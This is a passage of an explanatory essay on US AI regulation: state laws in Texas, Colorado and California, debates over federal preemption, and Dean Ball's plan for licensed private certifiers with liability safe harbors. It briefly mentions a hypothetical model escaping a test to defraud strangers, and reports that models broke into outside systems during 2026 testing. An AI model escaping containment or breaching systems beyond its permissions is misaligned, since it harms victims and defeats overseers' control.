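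Neither measure survived in its original form. Texas replaced HB 1709 with HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed on June 22, 2025, and which took effect on January 1, 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), the law includes a program for supervised experiments and several safe harbors, which protect companies that meet stated conditions. It prohibits building or using AI with the intent to discriminate. A worse outcome for one group is not enough to prove a violation, according to Law360's *Unique Aspects Of Texas' Approach To AI Regulation*. Ball had written in January that requiring companies to write assessments would have little point if the law covered only intentional discrimination, and Texas dropped most of that paperwork. The result is close to conduct regulation, but it would not cover the hospital program, because its designers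 meant no harm.

Colorado's law never took effect. The legislature postponed it to June 30, 2026. Before that date, the US Justice Department joined a legal challenge and a court blocked enforcement, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). On May 14, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments but keeps duties to inform consumers and retain records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. When Polis signed it, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine cautioned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay that date.

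### Federal preemption

Ball responded to bills like SB 1047 by calling for federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. He first made the case at length in June 2024 with Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota. In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) wanted Congress to stop states from regulating the development of models but leave them free to regulate most uses. They doubted that California, with a $60 billion deficit, could hire the experts it needed, and they warned of a patchwork of conflicting rules for products sold nationwide online. Most of all, they objected that California would be choosing a level of risk for all Americans, most of whom can't vote there.

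That fall, Ball turned the idea into a draft bill with Brian Chau and Van Lindberg of the Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group. Its central rule was a rebuttable presumption that a user who misused a model and hurt someone else was responsible for the harm. The user could overturn that presumption by showing that a failure of the model caused the harm. In his newsletter, From the New World, Chau explained that states would keep their own rules on fraud, deepfakes and industries such as medicine. He acknowledged that one reason was that established industries like their existing rules and would fight to keep them.

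The draft would therefore have stopped another SB 1047 but left states plenty of room for laws like Colorado's, which Ball considered worse. He didn't want to bar states from regulating AI altogether. His Mercatus paper *The Deepfake Challenge*, from the same season, accepts that states have a legitimate need to act on deepfakes as long as Congress hasn't acted.

In 2025 the House passed a broader measure, a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill, and the Alliance for the Future (2025) urged the Senate to keep it. Supporters later cut the period to five years, but the Senate removed the moratorium by a vote of 99 to 1, as Farlow recounts in *Hal 9000 "among the Several States"*. The AI Action Plan, which Ball had helped draft at the White House, appeared the same month and endorsed what the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called "a more limited version" of preemption.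 It proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules while leaving prudent state laws alone.

President Trump went further on December 11, 2025, with an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In it, he directed the White House science office to recommend legislation that would override conflicting state laws (Mitchell 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). Those recommendations, which came in March 2026, are the framework that Marar of Mercatus praised.

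In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill in response. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would block state laws on developing AI models for three years but not laws on using them. Ball and Rozenshtein had made nearly the same distinction in 2024, though this doesn't prove that the lawmakers took it from them.

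### Is there a patchwork?

Supporters of preemption often cite the number of state bills. The Alliance for the Future told the Senate that more than a thousand were pending. Ball called that number accurate but misleading in *What's up with the States?*, published in Hyperdimensional after he left the White House. Many of the bills ordered a study or repeated existing law, and he thought only several dozen would really regulate anything.

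Two groups used figures like these to attack the case for preemption. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) cited Ball's own estimate and found that 62% of the 219 AI bills signed by that September came from states Trump had won. California ranked first in active bills but only 12th in bills signed, partly because Newsom had not yet acted on many of that year's bills.

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, reached a similar conclusion in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, its April 2026 review of 276 state laws. The review cites a count in which states enacted only 136 of the 1,136 AI bills introduced in 2025. Just 26 of the new laws directly regulated AI companies. The wide gap between the totals of 136 and 219 suggests that the counters defined "AI law" differently.

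These figures show that companies don't face a thousand new laws. They don't measure how much the remaining laws cost, or whether any of them conflict. A single California law can also matter more than many laws from other states. SB 1047, for example, would have applied to any developer that distributed a covered model in California, and Ball described it as "approximately federal." But the complaint that one state sets the rule for everyone is nearly the opposite of the complaint about a patchwork of state laws.

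That complaint is stronger, and it doesn't depend on counting bills. Its weakness is that Congress had passed nothing to replace state laws. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who shared some of Ball's doubts about SB 1047, made this point on the podcast after the veto. He argued that opponents who had said AI safety was a job for Congress should now get Congress to do it.

### Ball on SB 53

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed that fall. The new law makes the largest AI companies publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. These are mostly the parts of SB 1047 that Ball had wanted to save.

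In the same post on the states, written shortly before the bill passed, he said its drafters had shown respect for technical reality and some restraint, which he thought "worthy of applause." He liked that the bill would let companies decide how to manage the risks and then require them to follow their own plans. New laws in Nevada and Illinois on AI and mental health alarmed him far more. As he read them, they might require a chatbot to refuse a lonely user who asked for help cheering up.

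He mostly worried that a later legislature could easily turn SB 53's duty to describe safety measures into a duty to adopt particular ones. He also expected the audits in the version he read to become box-checking exercises, thought the definition of a reportable incident was too broad, and wasn't sure whom the law would help. Still, he found the dangers it addresses "believable enough," unlike the science-fiction dangers of April 2024.

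Soon after Newsom signed SB 53, Ball modeled a federal bill on it in Hyperdimensional's *"Be It Enacted"*. Companies that spend heavily on AI research would have to disclose how they test for and reduce severe risks. Developers of widely used chatbots would have to publish how they intend their models to behave, including toward children. In return, the bill would bar states for three years from passing new laws aimed at AI developers on pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health. General laws on consumer protection, civil rights and privacy would still apply, and people could still sue over harm.

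Ball considered disclosure a modest concession in exchange for three years of preemption. It would be modest for the companies, since most of the leading ones already write such documents. The states would give up more, because although they would learn about dangers sooner, in those four areas they would have to wait for Congress or rely on laws written before chatbots were widely used.

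## What did Dean Ball propose for the most advanced AI?

In April 2025, before he suggested trading disclosure for preemption, Ball proposed a bigger trade for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would let these companies volunteer for oversight by private bodies that the government licenses. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a developer's models could generally no longer sue the developer. Ball was then a research fellow at Mercatus and a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of oversight.

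### Ten thousand frauds in a day

The brief Ball had worked on with Mittelsteadt six months earlier favored conduct regulation. Ball still wanted the authorities to pursue people who commit crimes with AI, and he expected after-the-fact enforcement to remain the main way of dealing with those crimes. But he no longer thought it was enough for the most advanced systems. He asked readers to suppose that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, committed 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law dealt only with illegal uses, the police would have to respond to every case, while the model's developer might have little or no duty to prevent the next one. Ball called it "fundamentally unjust" to leave the whole burden to law enforcement and taxpayers.

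The example is persuasive because the developer can often act with much less effort than the police. The police would have to investigate 10,000 frauds after the victims had lost their money, and many of the culprits would be anonymous or abroad. A developer that watches for suspicious use might stop most of the frauds with one change to its system. Ball also expected any expensive AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year, so criminals will soon be able to afford whatever frontier developers can do now.

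### The case against a single regulator

Ball argues against creating a federal agency for AI. He draws on public choice economics, the study of how the incentives of officials, politicians and interest groups shape policy. Its best-known warning is that companies come to influence the agency that regulates them, often without corruption, because they understand the technology better than the officials do.

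Ball worried even more about schools, hospitals, banks, law firms and media companies. All of them could lose business to AI, and they include some of the strongest lobbies in the country. An agency with broad power over AI would give them a single place to ask for rules that protect their work. They might ask, for example, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession. Ball thinks legislators should settle such conflicts openly instead of passing them to a supposedly technical agency.

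He also doubted that Congress would pay for a good regulator. Both parties support the limits on exporting advanced chips to China, yet the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces them, was short of money and relied on outdated computer systems. Ball conceded that the American and British AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, hired good experts.

Ball's plan also needs a government commission, which the same interest groups could lobby. He would make it a less attractive target by denying it broad rulemaking authority and limiting it to preventing physical injury and loss of property. Those limits should help, but a legislature that could impose them on a commission could also impose them on an ordinary agency.

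### The case against lawsuits over misuse

Tort liability already gives developers some reason to be careful, and SB 1047 would have relied on it. Ball thinks liability works reasonably well for companies that use AI and for products such as robots and self-driving cars, but he objects to holding the developer of a general-purpose model liable when a customer misuses it.

Ball mainly compares AI developers to telephone and electricity companies. Someone who loses money to a telephone swindler can't sue the phone company. A power company may have to pay if its badly maintained lines start a fire, but not if a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. Ball says American law protects such companies because people can use and misuse their services for almost anything. He imagines a world of apes in which someone discovers a spring whose water gives human intelligence to anyone who drinks it.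 If the seller were liable for everything the drinkers did, nobody would sell the water for long.

But an AI developer, unlike the seller of the water, has some control over what its customers do next. It can watch for suspicious use, close accounts and train its model to refuse requests, and Ball's own list of desirable safeguards includes monitoring. Negligence law also makes a company liable only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Ball answers that nobody knows what reasonable care means for AI, and that judges and juries with no expertise would decide it one odd case at a time. He also expects lawyers to sue whoever has the most money. If a startup's product does harm while running on a large developer's model, the large developer is the obvious target, even if the startup was the careless one.

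Ball adds that lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. By the estimates he cites, only about half the money awarded reaches victims, and the rest goes to lawyers and other costs. The federal program for people injured by vaccines, which replaces most lawsuits against manufacturers, gets about 85% of its money to them. This comparison does little to support his proposal, because the vaccine program pays the people who can no longer sue and Ball's plan has no such fund. Lawsuits also give companies a reason to avoid accidents, even if only half of what they pay reaches victims.

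Ball would keep developers liable for harm they cause by using their own models. He writes that if a model escaped from an OpenAI test and began defrauding strangers, the company "could and likely should" face a lawsuit. This exception became important in 2026, when models from several companies broke into outside systems during testing. No customer had misused the models, so the safe harbor would not have protected their developers.

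### How private governance would work

Ball took the basic idea, called regulatory markets, from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Governments license several private regulators, which compete for the business of the companies they oversee. In *Regulatory Markets*, the journal version of a paper Ball read in 2023, Hadfield and Clark (2026) say this should make up for two weaknesses in how governments regulate now. Officials struggle to turn legal goals into technical requirements, and when they rely on industry to do it, private companies end up making choices about values that the public should make. Hadfield and Clark would require every company to choose a regulator, but Ball would make this optional.

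Under Ball's plan, Congress or a state legislature would first create a commission. A federal one might include the head of the AI Safety Institute, the director of the White House science office, and members appointed by the president and Congress, preferably from outside government. The commission would license private bodies with technical skill and independence from the industry.

Each private body would write its own safety and security standards. Developers who wanted a certificate would apply to the body of their choice, which would audit them once a year against its standards. Ball wants several bodies so that they compete on cost and method and some can specialize, for instance in open-weight models. He also expects the bodies to use AI to write tests and monitor developers, and he doubts that a government agency would adopt such tools quickly.

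A certified developer gets a safe harbor from all tort liability for other people's misuse of its models. It can still face claims under consumer protection or civil rights law. It loses the safe harbor if its conduct is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body can also withdraw protection if the developer breaks the standards.

Suppose a developer called Larch sells agents that pay bills and book travel. It chooses a licensed body called Beacon, whose standards require Larch to test its agents against known scams, monitor their use and report incidents. Beacon audits Larch and certifies it. Months later, a gang uses a new trick to get Larch's agents to defraud 10,000 people of $500 each in a day. The victims can sue the gang if they can find it, but they can't sue Larch.

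If Larch had turned off its monitoring to save money and told Beacon it was still running, the victims could sue because Larch had been deceitful. If Beacon knew and did nothing, the commission could take away its license, and every developer Beacon certified would then lose its protection, including those that followed the rules. Ball designed this group penalty to prevent a race to the bottom, in which developers choose the most lenient certifier. It gives a careful company a reason to avoid a lax certifier, since the company could lose the safe harbor because of someone else's accident.

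The plan is hardest to defend when the developer is merely careless. If Larch's engineers knew about a gap in their defenses and took a month to close it, a jury might find ordinary negligence, which isn't enough to remove the safe harbor. Beacon could withdraw the certificate, but Ball doesn't say whether Larch would then lose protection for harm already done. If it didn't, the victims would bear the loss.

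Nobody needs permission to build or release a model under this plan, so it keeps the default of permissionless innovation. Ball acknowledges that it is still preemptive, because its standards are meant to prevent harm.

### Regulating companies instead of models

A compulsory system needs a rule about which developers it covers. That July, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed basing the rule on the company. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration and do not endorse particular duties for the companies above it.

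Besides the trouble that OpenAI's o1 caused for compute thresholds, they argue that computation is getting harder to count. It is unclear whether to include the computation one model uses to write practice problems for another, or the computation spent on a training run that crashed and had to restart. It is also unclear whether a new model is covered if it uses a much more efficient design that a covered model discovered. Lawmakers could settle these questions, but different states might settle them differently, and companies would adjust their training to stay below the threshold. Spending also changes, but more slowly, and legislators without technical training can follow it.

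A company can also be dangerous for reasons unrelated to any one model. It might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or hire someone who sabotages its security. It might run hundreds of small models that together are more capable than one big model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, which the United States regulates largely as institutions because a bank's failure can suddenly make a sound product risky. A drug, by contrast, seldom becomes more dangerous after the manufacturer ships it, so regulators can examine each drug separately.

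Ball and Ramakrishnan considered using dangerous abilities as the trigger, but saw that this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities. A spending trigger avoids that problem but misses a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply. The two accept this partly because they want to spare startups, and partly because they expect new dangers to appear first at the companies that spend the most.

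### Three objections

The California Senate Judiciary Committee raised the most obvious objection to a safe harbor in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), its analysis of a bill with a similar plan. Fear of lawsuits gives a company a reason to keep looking for dangers, but a company with a certificate would have "little economic reason" to do more than the certificate requires. The committee expected safety to become a matter of checking boxes.

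Ball replies that the certifier would demand more care than the law does now, and that a developer could lose its certificate. He also offers weaker versions of the safe harbor. It might cover only harms below some limit, such as $500 million in damage, or certification might create a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. He admits that some companies might not join on those terms. But the presumption seems better for the public, because it rewards a developer for meeting the standards without denying a remedy to victims of ordinary carelessness.

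Another objection is that developers would capture their certifiers, because a private body needs customers and the easiest way to attract them is to be lenient. Ball would require certifiers' staff to sell their shares in AI companies, limit how many staff come from the industry, and keep recent industry employees off certifiers' boards. His group penalty also helps, but it becomes harder to use as a certifier grows. A commission might hesitate to revoke the license of a body that certified most of the leading developers, because doing so would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once.

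AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. This gives the assessor a better incentive than Ball's plan does, but it depends on insurers being willing to sell the policies. Ball recounts how uncertainty about lawsuits in the 1980s left makers of vaccines and airplanes, among others, unable to afford insurance or sometimes to get it at all.

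The last objection is that the plan may be unconstitutional. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set working hours for their competitors. It has since allowed private bodies to help run federal programs if a government agency stays in control, most recently in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Ball's paper doesn't discuss these limits. His plan would be easier to defend in court because developers join voluntarily and the commission can revoke a license. But the commission does not write or approve the standards, and the people who lose the right to sue haven't agreed to give it up. A group of California consumer and child advocates made a related complaint about SB 813, saying it gave the state's attorney general too little direction on how to choose the private bodies.

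### What became of SB 813

Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, turned SB 813 into a private governance bill in March 2025, shortly before Ball's paper appeared. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told the Judiciary Committee that it was one of only a handful of organizations likely to qualify as certifiers. That was an awkward position for a sponsor, and because Ball was a Fathom fellow when he wrote his paper, it is also a reason to read the paper with some care.

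The bill's first safe harbor was much broader than Ball's. It protected businesses that used a certified product as well as the developer, and victims could overcome it only by proving intentional misconduct. The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but sends its cars out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. Under that safe harbor, the pedestrian's family could not have sued. This criticism of the bill is fair, but it doesn't apply to Ball's plan, which excludes self-driving cars and doesn't protect businesses that deploy AI.

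In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the safe harbor with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. He also agreed to have the private bodies certify particular models and applications instead of companies, the opposite of what Ball recommended. The bill stalled in another committee that May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and the Senate passed a revised version in January 2026. By summer the bill no longer protected developers from lawsuits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a version in which a new state commission would write the safety standards. In August McNerney dropped the commission too, and the software trade group BSA welcomed the change.

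Governor Newsom signed what remained of the bill on September 9, 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for recognizing "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI risks. These organizations may charge the companies they examine, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. No company has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from AI, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The state's trial lawyers had wanted something close to this in 2025, when they argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good standards.

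So California kept Ball's private examiners but removed the reward meant to attract developers to them. The law will show whether companies value a good reputation enough to pay for an audit without that reward. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both bills and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. Ball had joined OpenAI two months earlier, but this was the company's statement, not his.

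Ball's own proposals had become more modest by then. The federal bill he drafted in the fall of 2025 relied on disclosure and left people free to sue. He had also predicted that the audits in an early version of SB 53 would become box-checking exercises. Those auditors would only have checked whether a company followed its own safety plan. Ball's own plan also depends on yearly audits, but its private bodies would write the standards and compete to improve them.

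### Outside audits in 2026

Other lawmakers have required audits or proposed requiring them. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires yearly independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). It applies to companies that both develop large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The draft federal bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have a government center license the auditors, much as Ball's commission would, but developers would have to hire them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in June 2026. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails outside testing, which would end the permissive default for the most advanced AI.

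The Illinois law gives outside auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, and the federal draft would require developers to let them see unredacted records, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) found that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lacked features standard in older industries. It called for secure access to confidential information and for four levels of assurance, so that outsiders could tell a brief inspection from continuous checking designed to withstand deception.
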